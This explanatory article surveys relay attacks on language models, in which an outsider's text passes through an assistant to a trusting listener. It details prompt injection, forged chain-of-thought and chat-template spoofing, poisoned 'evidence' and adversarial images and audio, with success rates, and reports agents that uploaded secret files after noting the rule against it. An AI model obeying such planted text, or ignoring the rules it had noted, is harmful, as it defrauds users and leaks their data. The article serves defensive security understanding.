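# Ventriloquist-Style Attacks: How an Adversary Speaks Through a Language Model

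## What it means for an attacker to speak through a language model

A ventriloquist-style attack, or relay attack, uses a language model to deceive someone. An outsider gets the model to pass on words or commands the outsider has chosen, and the recipient thinks they come from the assistant itself, the person using it, or the company that runs it. Language models now read email, summarise web pages and operate other software on people's behalf, so a lot of text written by strangers passes through them to people who trust the result.

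Every such attack involves an attacker, a model, a listener, and an apparent speaker. The attacker writes text, or alters an image or a recording, that the model later processes along with its other input. The listener is the person, tool (such as a payment service), or other app that receives the model's output and acts on it. The apparent speaker is the party the listener treats as the source of the content. The attack succeeds when the listener acts on the attacker's chosen content as if the apparent speaker had said it.

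An attacker can choose content without composing it. In some experiments the model repeats a fixed string, while in others the attacker sets only a goal, such as getting a person to open a link, and the model writes the words. The attacker counts as choosing the content in both cases. Tools have no beliefs about who is speaking, so here a payment service "attributes" a request to a customer when it runs the request under that customer's login and records it under that customer's name.

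### An email about an invoice

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant to read a supplier's latest email and deal with the invoice. The email actually came from an outsider who forged the supplier's address or broke into its mailbox. The assistant can read the inbox, make payments from the firm's account, and message a finance agent, a second AI system that keeps the ledger and approves large payments. The outsider's text can appear in three places in the assistant's output.

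| Branch | What the assistant passes on | Listener | Apparent speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | A false sentence, for instance that the supplier's new bank details passed a check | The bookkeeper | The assistant |
| Payment | A payment request containing the outsider's account number | The payment service | The bookkeeper |
| Note | A false message that the bookkeeper has approved the change | The finance agent | The assistant, or the bookkeeper behind it |

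The summary is the hardest branch to pin down, although it looks the simplest. If the assistant reports that "the email gives new bank details", the bookkeeper still knows whose claim it is. Any deception comes from the forged address, as in ordinary phishing, and the assistant only relays the message. If the assistant reports that the new details passed a check, it is making the claim itself. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at, illustrates the difference between quoting and saying with the story of an actor who secretly added a wedding promise to a colleague's copy of the script. The colleague spoke the line on set as part of the play, and the puzzle was whether the promise was binding.

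In the payment branch, the attacker doesn't have to persuade the assistant to do anything unusual, because the bookkeeper asked for a payment. Programmers distinguish control flow (which actions happen, and in what order) from data flow (which values go into those actions). Here the control flow is correct, since the assistant makes a payment as requested, but one value in the data flow is wrong.

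*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection, makes a related distinction between "tool-selection manipulation" and "content-only manipulation", illustrated by two attacks on the same user task. In the first, the planted text instructs the agent to email the user's cloud files to a stranger. In the second, it only instructs the agent to add a sentence to its final answer, giving the stranger's address as the contact for file support. The second is a small ventriloquist-style attack, since the agent sends no files and the reader sees the assistant recommending a helpdesk.

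An omission can make the note to the finance agent misleading. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) examines what happens downstream when a claim of authorization loses the wording that marked it as unverified. Its controlled test removes only that wording and keeps the action and the claim the same. In the invoice case, "an email states that the bookkeeper approved this" becomes "the bookkeeper approved this", and the finance agent cannot tell from the message alone that the approval is unverified.

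### One sequence of text

All three branches depend on how a language model receives its input. Before each reply, ordinary software joins everything the model should take into account into a single sequence, the context window. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the user's request, and any email, web page or search result the task calls for. It can also hold images and sound in encoded form. Labels called roles mark who supposedly wrote each part. The roles are usually *system* for the developer, *user* for the person asking, *assistant* for the model's own earlier output and *tool* for output from other software.

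Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *(Ab)using Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, write the arrangement out for a chatbot. Let x₁, x₂, … stand for the user's messages, y₁, y₂, … for the replies, ∥ for joining end to end, and θ for the model. Then the history is

h = x₁ ∥ y₁ ∥ … ∥ xₙ₋₁ ∥ yₙ₋₁

and the next reply is yₙ = θ(h ∥ xₙ). The function has one input. When the assistant fetches the supplier's email e, the input becomes h ∥ xₙ ∥ e, and the outsider's sentences sit in the same string as the bookkeeper's request. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, describes the result as "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens", tokens being the short units into which software cuts text for a model. The role labels are tokens too. They inform the model about authorship without enforcing anything, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026)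 traces successful attacks to cues of authorship that an outsider can forge.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool call is a structured request containing a function's name and its arguments, such as "pay", an account number and an amount. Other software runs the call and adds the result to the context window, where the model reads it before deciding on the next step. Anything in the window that an outsider could have written is untrusted content. This may be most of the window for an agent that reads mail or browses the web.

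Prompt injection is the practice of getting a model to treat untrusted text as an instruction. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022 and attributes the problem to "gluing together trusted instructions and untrusted input". He named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database code into a form that expects, say, a name, and the server runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the visitor's value separately, so that the value is never run as code. In his original post, Willison wished for the same separation in language models, with one parameter for instructions and others for data, but said he had no idea how feasible it was. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) groups the problem with older ones that include buffer overflows, where an overlong piece of data spills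 into memory that the computer then runs as commands.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) showed that simple handwritten inputs could make GPT-3 abandon its assigned task and output content the attacker specified, or reveal the application's hidden instructions. The paper named the first attack goal hijacking and the second prompt leaking. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker stays out of the conversation and puts instructions in a web page or an email that a model later reads on someone else's behalf. The invoice case is indirect, and so are most relay attacks, because an attacker who speaks through a model usually wants another person to receive the message.

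### The first systematic account

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection and gave the first overview of what it makes possible. Researchers had until then assumed that the person prompting the model was the attacker. Greshake and colleagues considered applications that fetch text from elsewhere, and compared a model's processing of that text to a computer's execution of arbitrary code. They listed several ways to deliver an injection: a poisoned page that a search engine retrieves, an email sent to the victim's assistant, a passage that a user copies and pastes without reading closely, and a short injection with instructions to fetch a longer one. They sorted the possible harms into information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of service.

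The discussion of manipulated content comes closest to the idea of ventriloquism. It describes the model as an "intermediate layer" between users and the information they ask for. An attacker can manipulate that layer, and users may still rely on it because it writes in a confident, authoritative tone and appears impartial. An attacker who controls the layer does not need to earn the user's trust, because the user already trusts the assistant.

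Their best-known demonstrations used Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in the Edge browser let the chatbot read whatever page was open, so the researchers put instructions in the HTML comments of their own test pages, where a visitor would not see them. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then began to ask about plans and work, learned that the user was a journalist, and got the user to give a name. It then offered a link with the name jumbled into the address. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker. The planted instructions were to persuade the user without raising suspicion, with no topics or techniques specified. In another session, the chatbot told the user about a free gift card that required an account check, and it added time pressure without being told to.

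The other two kinds of listener appear in the same paper, in a mock email application that the researchers built on a language model. The model read an incoming message, called a tool to look up the user's address book, and forwarded the injection to the contacts, whose own assistants might read it.

These results are transcripts chosen to show what is feasible, and they are less useful as measurements. In the Bing sessions, the chatbot said what the attacker wanted, but the researchers played the victim, so nobody was deceived. The sessions therefore did not try the last step of the test above, in which a listener acts on what the chatbot says. The researchers' attempts on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were much less effective inside larger projects.

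*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) later reported on a far larger public competition and sorted the attack attempts by strategy. Attempts that hid the instruction inside legitimate-looking material succeeded 3.4 percent of the time across 103,305 tries, and blunt commands to override the rules succeeded at the same rate across 50,086. That rate is low for any single message, but an attacker can send email in bulk, and the first strategy alone succeeded about 3,500 times.

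### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for half of this problem, the confused deputy, long before language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to that directory, which also held the firm's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write to the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

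Hardy found no faulty line of code to blame. The routine that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters". It acted with authority from both its own licence and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare tried a command that let a program switch between the two, but this added complexity and soon proved too coarse. Hardy preferred capabilities, a scheme in which the reference that identifies a file also carries the permission to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would then have had to supply a permission that they did not have.

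The payment branch has the same structure. The assistant holds the bookkeeper's authority to pay, the outsider supplies a value, and the payment service checks only the authority. This kind of attack does not require injection. *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (Stack Overflow, 2026) applies Hardy's term to an attack on Meta's support assistant, in which a stranger redirected the recovery email of a celebrity's account. The assistant ran a valid series of permitted operations for whoever was talking to it. A human support worker might have found the request odd and refused. The systems behind the assistant had relied on that discretion, which no one had written down as a rule.

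Quarkslab's *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem* goes further and treats injection as only the route in, with the confused deputy as the root cause. This explanation is persuasive for payments and for much of what passes between agents, but it fits the summary badly. The assistant's job is to write to the bookkeeper, so a false sentence in a summary uses no permission that the assistant should have lacked. The outsider is using the assistant's credibility, which no access rule governs.

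### Jailbreaks and honest mistakes

In a jailbreak, a person gets a model to produce something its makers have forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. That person wants the output and knows how it came about, so no listener is deceived. Bagdasaryan and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from indirect injections by the role of the user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in an indirect injection. The Meta case shows why it is safer to look at whether the listener is deceived. There the attacker did the typing, as in a jailbreak, but the account system treated the request as coming from an authorised support channel.

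Jailbreaking and prompt injection techniques overlap. Greshake and colleagues used jailbreak wording in some of their injections. They found that Bing Chat ended a conversation when a user typed such wording but did not block it when it came from a web page.

A model can also mislead people without an attacker. In early 2023, as Greshake and colleagues noted, search chatbots made factual mistakes and cited each other's errors without any adversarial prompting. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a case that is harder to separate from an attack, in which agents keep written notes about what their users have and have not permitted. In one setting, with no attacker present, the notes came to record permission that nobody had given for up to 45.4 percent of unauthorized requests. Once such an entry existed, the agents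 that read it acted on it in 99.0 percent of trials. A finance agent that received a false approval like this would see exactly what it sees in the third branch of the invoice case. The difference in cause matters for the remedy, because blocking outside text would not prevent these errors.

Other cases fall between the two. Models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. The security company Aviatrix cites a study of about 576,000 code samples in which 19.7 percent of recommended packages were invented. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for downloads. The harm reaches the user through the assistant's advice, but the case fails the first clause of the test because the model chose the name and the attacker registered it afterwards. Willison (2026) made a similar distinction in August, when a reader pointed out that the model had not followed a malicious instruction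 in an exploit he had described as prompt injection. He agreed and suggested "confused environment attack" instead.

### What other people call it

"Ventriloquist-style attack" is a descriptive phrase that no paper has established as a standard term. Researchers and companies use related terms, but each covers only part of what the phrase describes.

Several terms use the image of laundering, which makes something of doubtful origin look clean. Aviatrix uses "trust laundering" to describe a model taking in an attacker's content and presenting it as its own advice or action. This is the closest match to the definition here, and it covers both people and tools, but it comes from a vendor's guide and isn't formally defined. Academic uses are narrower. *Silence Is Endorsement* uses "verification-status laundering" for the loss of a warning between agents. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory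 Against Poisoning* (2026) applies the word to stored text that gains authority through a paraphrase, an echo from a trusted tool, or repeated copies that look like independent confirmation. Cerruti and colleagues, as their title shows, use it where there is no attacker.

Other names for these attacks refer to the victim. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, defines "human-in-the-loop traps" as attacks in which the agent is the vector and the human overseer is the target. Its examples include summaries that a non-expert would approve and outputs that tire a reviewer into approving by reflex. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin as writing that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, but the paper calls the targeting of overseers "largely unexplored" and expects sophisticated versions in the future.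 The paper is more accurate about the systematic evidence, though the 2023 Bing Chat gift card case already followed the basic pattern.

People who build defences tend to name the attack for leaving an agent's actions unchanged. A text-to-text attack changes only the words a person reads, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) lists such harms among those that controls on an agent's actions do not stop. One variety is Bagdasaryan and colleagues' "targeted-output attack", in which an altered picture or recording makes a chatbot return a string the attacker chose. *Prompt inception*, from the security firm Guardio, is concerned with propaganda, where one manipulated model repeats a falsehood to millions of people. In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, Andi Ahmeti,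 a researcher at the security company Permiso, describes a trust boundary problem instead of labelling the attack, in which material from a stranger's web page appeared inside ChatGPT's answers as links, QR codes and system-style messages.

IBM's *Audio-jacking* uses the puppet image for a different attack. The researchers intercepted a live phone call and had a language model replace any bank account number with a false one, spoken in a clone of the speaker's voice. They likened this to turning the callers into "dummy puppets". Much as in the invoice case, the listener gets a false account number from a source they trust. But the attacker controls the model from the start, so there is no trusted assistant to take over.

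## Why a model mistakes an outsider's text for its user's or its own

An outsider who doesn't run the model can reach it only through the text it reads, and most of that text arrives with a label that should make the model less willing to obey it. Model makers train their models to follow the system and user roles and to treat tool text as information. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) condenses several vendors' published rules into a ranking of authority, in which web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files and messages from sub-agents have none. A planted command can succeed when the model treats it as coming from a source higher in that ranking.

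### From a chat to a row of tokens

When the bookkeeper's assistant opens the supplier's email, the software around the model holds the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A model can't take a list as input, so the software applies a chat template, a set of formatting rules that joins the messages into one text. The template marks the start and end of each message and puts the name of the role at the start. A tokenizer then converts the text into a sequence of numbers, one per token, from which the model computes the next token. In that sequence, the email comes somewhere after the bookkeeper's request, with the word "tool" in front.

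An outsider could type a copy of the marker into an email and so appear to start a new message. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual protection, which is to make the markers special tokens, dedicated entries in the model's vocabulary that only the template can insert. If an email spells out the same characters, the tokenizer breaks them into several ordinary tokens. The model therefore receives different numbers for the copy and the real marker, even though they look identical on a screen.

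So the input contains enough information to tell who wrote what. The correct rule is to go back to the latest genuine marker and read the role after it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can carry out this rule with only two layers. But no software outside the model enforces the rule, and developers couldn't stop tool tokens from affecting the answer, because then the assistant couldn't summarise the email. Training determines how much the markers and role names affect the model's output.

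Ordinary training does little to make them count properly. In everyday chats, users write requests and tools return data, so a model can guess the role from the wording alone. It can also look for anything that resembles a marker. Edelman and colleagues compare these two shortcuts with the correct rule:

| How the model works out the role | Ordinary chat | Outsider imitates a user's wording | Outsider imitates the markers | Outsider imitates both |
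|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the wording | Right | Fooled | Right | Fooled |
| From anything that looks like a marker | Right | Right | Fooled | Fooled |
| From genuine markers only | Right | Right | Right | Right |

All three methods give the right answer on ordinary chats, so a model trained only on such chats can learn any of them, or a mixture.

### Reading the role from the model's internal state

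*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* introduced role probes, which measure the role a model assigns to text internally. At every token a model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train afterwards to predict some label from hidden states. Real chats would have made poor training data here, because tags and writing style go together in them and the probe could have learned either. The researchers instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in the tags of five roles: system, user, chain of thought, assistant and tool. (The chain of thought is the working that a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers.) Since the wording was the same under every role, the probe could learn only what the tags do to the hidden state. For a token t with hidden state hₜ, the paper defines

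Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

and defines "CoTness", for chain of thought, and the other scores in the same way.

The researchers tried the probes on a short chat about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning averaged 85 percent CoTness with the correct tags and 83 percent with every tag removed. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the reasoning still averaged 85 percent CoTness and only 2 percent Userness. The probes had learned from tags alone but responded to style, which suggests that tags and style feed the same internal signal and that style affects it more strongly.

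The pattern held for 200 conversations on four open models. Inside tool tags, user-style text kept a Userness of 76 to 88 percent, and assistant-style text kept an "Assistantness" of 85 to 98 percent. A web page that reads like one of the assistant's earlier replies therefore registers mostly as the assistant's own words. However, a probe can only show that a hidden state contains some information, and experiments on behaviour are needed to test whether the model acts on it.

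### Forged reasoning

The paper's main attack, CoT Forgery, imitates the chain of thought. A second language model writes a paragraph that mimics the target's private reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is allowed. In one experiment, the researchers used the attack as a jailbreak, sending six OpenAI models 313 harmful requests along with such paragraphs. Without the forgery, the models had complied with at most 4 percent of the requests. With it, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80 percent of the time, and the three GPT-5 models between 17 and 52 percent.

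In the agent version of the attack, the researchers hid a command in a Wikipedia page that an agent had been asked to summarise. The agent had access to a command line and a file of secret credentials, and the hidden command told it to upload the file. Across 100 pages, the command alone worked 0 to 2 percent of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26 percent of the time. With forged reasoning beside it, the command worked 56 to 70 percent of the time on every model, counting any attempt to upload the file as a success. In one transcript, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent noted that uploading secrets was against the rules but followed the forged paragraph anyway.

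The forgeries' success depended heavily on their style and hardly at all on the quality of their arguments. Forgeries that cited the user's green shirt or lucky coin as grounds for complying succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for plausible ones. When a language model rewrote each forgery in normal prose but kept the argument, average success fell from 61 to 10 percent. Smaller edits had smaller effects. Changing only the clipped, note-like syntax lowered success to 26 percent, and replacing only the phrase "The user" lowered it to 42 percent. The paper attributes the results of these edits to gpt-oss-20b, but the starting figure of 61 percent matches the six-model average, and gpt-oss-20b scored above 80 percent in the main experiment. The order of the effects is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

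This is good causal evidence about style, because the researchers changed the style and kept the argument as constant as a rewrite allows. On the probe, the forged text averaged 79 percent CoTness, above the 68 percent of the model's genuine reasoning, and the rewritten text averaged 29 percent. The experiment doesn't prove that the attacks failed *because* the model no longer took the text for its own reasoning. The rewriting might also have made the text easier to recognise as someone else's attempt to persuade.

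### How well Userness predicts an attack

The paper's other agent experiment is closer to the usual threat, in which a planted command passes for the user's. The researchers wrote 212 templates to put around one fixed upload command. They stated in plain words where the text came from in 73 templates, copied the chat formatting of other models in 42, used small variations on such formatting in 67, and gave no hint of a role in the 30 controls. In each of 1,000 trials, gpt-oss-20b read one of ten Wikipedia pages with a randomly chosen template inside it. The researchers measured Userness over the command alone.

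Attack success rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2 percent in the lowest group to 70 percent in the highest. Only 24 percent of the templates included a claim that the text came from the user, but those templates made up the entire top 5 percent by Userness. A sentence stating that the following text was from the user, with no special formatting, was enough to raise the text's Userness.

Templates that claim to come from the user might simply be better attacks, whatever the probe says. To check, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that included the claimed role. With U for Userness and p for the probability of success, their estimates give

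ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01·U + 0.84·(claims user) − 0.64·(claims tool)

where each bracket is 1 if the template makes that claim and 0 if it doesn't. Every ten-point rise in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, whatever role the template claims. Userness is therefore a strong predictor within this experiment, which covers one model and one command. It remains a correlation, because some other property of a template could raise both Userness and compliance.

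A direct test would change the internal signal and leave the text alone. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on small open models in *Readable Before Actionable*. They found the direction in the hidden state that separates an instruction from the same words presented as data. When the hidden state of Qwen-2.5-7B moved too far towards "instruction", they pushed it back along that direction. This cut attack success from 46 to 26 percent on controlled tasks, without reducing performance on harmless ones. In a separate test of tool calls, the same edit reduced the use of malicious arguments from 88.2 to 12.4 percent.

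However, the direction seems to encode more than who wrote the text. In another test, both prompts were real user requests, one for the weather and one for a sum. Copying only the component along this direction from one run to the other, in the later layers, switched the model's choice of tool in 82 to 98 percent of cases. The edits show that this part of the hidden state influences what the model does, but they don't isolate a representation of who is speaking.

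Other evidence suggests that role confusion is only part of the explanation. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), by Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI, compares five internal signals on two newer open models. A signal's score is how often it ranked a successful attack above a harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their version of the role probe scored 0.82 and 0.80, while a measure of how far the model's attention had drifted from the user's task scored 0.95 and 0.89. They also cite a study of Qwen3-8B that examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47 percent of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to protect the user.

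### Forging whole conversations

An outsider can imitate the markers as well as the wording. Chang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *ChatInject*, planted commands in tool results on two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which simulate agents at work with tools for tasks such as banking and messaging. In the simplest version they put the command inside a copy of the target's own chat formatting, so that it looked like a new message from the user. In a longer version they forged seven turns of earlier conversation, in which a "user" explains why the action is needed and an "assistant" agrees to do it. The forged assistant turns make this ventriloquism in two voices. Averaged over the six open models in the study, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

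| What the tool result contained | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| A command in plain text | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| The command in forged chat formatting | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| A forged conversation in plain text | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| A forged conversation in forged chat formatting | 52.3% | 39.0% |

On InjecAgent, the forged conversation succeeded less often than the blunt command until the formatting was added, and then it succeeded most often, so the persuasive story alone can't explain the result. The effect also varied widely between models. GLM-4.5 never carried out the plain command on InjecAgent, but carried out 57.3 percent of the formatted ones. Grok-2's rate barely changed (16.5 to 17.7 percent), which Chang and colleagues attribute to a chat template with only weak separators to imitate.

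The attacker doesn't need to know the exact template. Chang and colleagues attacked three closed models, whose templates are secret, using formatting copied from open models. On AgentDojo, the gpt-oss template raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4 to 40.1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more resistant on that benchmark, where no borrowed template succeeded more than 10.3 percent of the time. They also corrupted a tenth of the characters in the forged formatting to get past filters that delete known markers, and the attacks still succeeded more often than plain text on all three models they tried this on. A misspelled marker can't become the real special token, so resemblance alone must produce much of the effect.

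The forgery often kept the agent from finishing the user's real task, which could reveal the attack. With formatted commands, Kimi-K2 finished that task in 35.0 percent of cases, down from 71.5 percent. The forged conversation told the agent to do the original task as well, and Kimi-K2 still finished it in 69.9 percent of cases, but this attack worked only 13.9 percent of the time.

Later models are still vulnerable to this. Edelman and colleagues measured how often a model carries out a task when the request comes from the real user and when it comes from a forged user message in a tool result. On AgentDojo's office tasks, GPT-5.4 carried out the task 49.8 percent of the time for real requests and 47.8 percent for forged ones. The rates for Claude Opus 5 were 28.6 and 29.7 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest ratio of forged to real success, with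 34.8 percent for real requests and 22.0 percent for forged ones. In these tests, the attacker could insert any characters. With more restrictive tool formats, forged requests still worked 83 to 87 percent as often as real ones on the two models they retested.

Comparing forged with real requests separates two failures that an attack's raw success rate combines. A model that refuses to delete a file no matter who asks looks safe on an ordinary benchmark, even if it can't tell its user's request from text on a web page.

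Edelman and colleagues also asked models directly whether a snippet came from a tool, after making either its wording or its formatting misleading. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely erred when the wording was misleading but failed when the formatting was fake, while GPT-5.4 had more trouble with the wording. This qualifies the emphasis on style in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, since models rely on both wording and formatting, in different proportions. A forgery that fakes both works on nearly all of them.

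### Could training fix it?

One could object that this problem is a gap in training. The correct rule is simple, a tiny network can carry it out, and developers can generate as many forged messages as they like to train against.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* distinguishes two ways a model can resist an attack. It can perceive that a command came from a web page, or it can recognise the command as a known kind of attack. The paper argues that current training mostly produces the second, and predicts that models will learn to flag forged reasoning as they learned to flag earlier tricks. But a model that learns to distrust text resembling its own reasoning must also distrust its real reasoning, and one that treats every upload as suspicious will resist uploading a file even when its user asks it to. The paper calls the result "a perpetual whack-a-mole problem".

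The reply is convincing against training on lists of attacks, but it doesn't show that training aimed at roles themselves would fail. Edelman and colleagues provide better evidence on that. They first trained a two-layer model on artificial conversations, and it learned to infer roles from wording. Further training against misleading wording fixed that weakness but made the model follow fake markers, which it had previously ignored. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B twice, once against each trick. Training against fake markers gave no protection against misleading wording. Training against misleading wording helped slightly with a few fake markers, reaching at most 36.2 percent accuracy, and not at all with imitations of Qwen's own format. Both times, the model did very well on unseen examples of the trick it had trained on, so a developer who tested only that trick would have thought the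 problem was solved.

Edelman and colleagues accept that future models trained on both kinds of forgery may be free of this weakness. But they worry that adding examples doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the right rule, and attackers who adapt to trained defences have repeatedly got past them. The software outside the model always has a record of each message's true role, so they suggest using a probe to raise an alarm when the model's internal representation of the role doesn't match. Their probe separated forged from clean messages almost perfectly, though it can't detect an injection that doesn't imitate a role.

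Clive Robinson, a reader commenting under Schneier (2026), *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, raised a different doubt when he wrote that people have never had infallible role perception either. He compared prompt injection to social engineering, the art of conning people. The comparison can go further, since many fraud victims know who is talking to them and are wrong only to trust what that person says.

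### Believing without obeying

Even if training worked and the bookkeeper's assistant always identified the supplier's email as tool text, it could still repeat as fact the email's claim that the new bank details had passed a check. Tool text is supposed to inform the answer. A model obeys an outsider when the outsider's text determines which task it carries out, and, loosely speaking, believes an outsider when it states the outsider's claim as fact. It should ignore an outsider's commands, but it may well need to use an outsider's claims, and should then attribute them.

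Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, make the same distinction between attacks meant to make a model obey and their own, which is meant to make it accept a claim. In their attack, Ghostwriter, a small language model first adds invented statistics, case studies and authoritative phrasing to a false or prejudiced statement, and a second model scores the result until it is good enough. The attacker then places this text in the target model's context, with a template instructing the model to work the claim into its answer whenever a question is relevant and to behave normally otherwise.

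A judge model rated on a ten-point scale how strongly each answer supported the false statement. On direct questions about medical falsehoods, the ratings for GPT-4o's answers rose from 2.6 to 7.6 when an ordinary model wrote the evidence, and to 9.0 when a specially tuned model wrote it. In small tests of 33 cases each, GPT-5.4 gave a strongly supportive answer (8 or more) in 23 cases with the ordinary model's evidence and 27 with the tuned model's. Yang and colleagues found that most of the resistance in such newer models came from a separate filter that blocked the input, and that the model endorsed the text when it got through.

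Because the template is an instruction, the experiment doesn't show that the models simply believed the evidence. When the researchers supplied the same evidence as plain context, the effect was weaker, and models tended to treat it as material to quote. The main tests also put the template directly into the user's input, which someone who controls only a web page can't do. In the invoice case, then, the assistant won't always state an email's false claim in its own voice.

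How an attacker packages a claim affects whether the model attributes it to a source or states it as its own. Yang and colleagues compared Ghostwriter with two older methods of poisoning search results, passing the older methods' text through the same template and collecting 20 answers per method. With the older methods, 70 and 55 percent of answers attributed the claim to an outside source. With Ghostwriter, 5 percent did, and readers of the rest had no sign that the claim came from someone else. In 65 percent of the Ghostwriter answers, the model added supporting arguments that the attacker had never supplied.

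A defence that looks only for commands misses such text, which may contain none. "The bank confirmed the new account on Monday" gives no instruction, imitates no role and resembles ordinary email text. Research on injection often excludes such cases by definition. Damianakis and Psounis define an injection as text that the model treats as a high-authority instruction, and they used that definition to assemble 444,498 attack instructions from twenty public datasets. A detector trained on such a collection learns to recognise instructions.

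A text's tone may also influence a model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* speculates that an enthusiastic product page could make the assistant more enthusiastic, and so more likely to recommend the product, even if the page contains no commands or false statements. The paper did not test this.

Checking the finished answer works better than searching the input for commands, at least for the claims in Ghostwriter. Two general-purpose checkers caught at most 55 percent of the manipulated answers. A safety model with a policy written for this attack caught 80.5 percent and wrongly flagged 1.4 percent of the originals. But that policy covered things like stereotypes and medical falsehoods, which a checker can detect from the answer alone. A wrong account number looks like any other, so a checker would need information about where it came from to catch it.

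## Attacks through images, sound and altered models

A suspicious bookkeeper could find the planted sentence by reading the supplier's email. If the supplier sends a scanned invoice or a voice message instead, an outsider can alter the pixels or the sound to make the model output a chosen sentence, and a person who looks or listens may notice nothing odd. An outsider who can tamper with the model before the firm installs it doesn't need to send anything.

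### A picture that dictates the answer

Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated the first kind of attack in 2023 on LLaVA and PandaGPT, two open models that accept images as well as text; PandaGPT also accepts sound. They first added the instruction openly, as words written on a picture or spoken in a recording, but this didn't work on either model. They then tried to alter a picture until its internal encoding matched that of a written instruction, but the two kinds of encoding were too far apart. They succeeded when they started from the output they wanted and searched for a change to the file that would produce it.

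Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, write down the goal of such a search for a noise made from scratch. For a change to an existing file, it becomes

maximise over δ: p(t₁ … tₙ | x + δ, s), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original file as a list of numbers, such as pixel values or sound samples, δ is the list of changes to those numbers, and s is the text prompt that accompanies the file. The tokens t₁ … tₙ are the attacker's chosen output, and p is the probability that the model produces exactly that output. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single number, and ε is the limit the attacker sets on it.

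To solve this, the attacker needs the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A program can use them to calculate whether raising or lowering each value in the image or sound would make the target text more likely. It makes these small changes and repeats the process, 5,000 times in Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments. The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so they use likely requests, such as "Can you describe this image?", in place of s. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no limit ε on the size of the changes, and some look like image-processing glitches. Later attacks added the limit.

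The attacker can make the model output a single phishing message or influence the rest of the conversation. In the second version, called dialog poisoning, the altered file makes the model write in its first reply that it will always follow some instruction, such as talking like a pirate. That reply stays in the conversation history and influences later answers. This doesn't depend on role confusion, because the model did write the sentence and its *assistant* label is correct. The model can still discuss what the picture shows. Cutting off the chatbot's web access doesn't prevent this, since the user uploads the file. However, the user sees the odd statement, and the paper gives only example dialogues, without success rates.

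### Hidden audio against voice assistants

Some voice assistants now feed sound directly into a language model that can also call tools. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked such models in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. Their attacker can alter a recording but can't see or change what the user asks about it.

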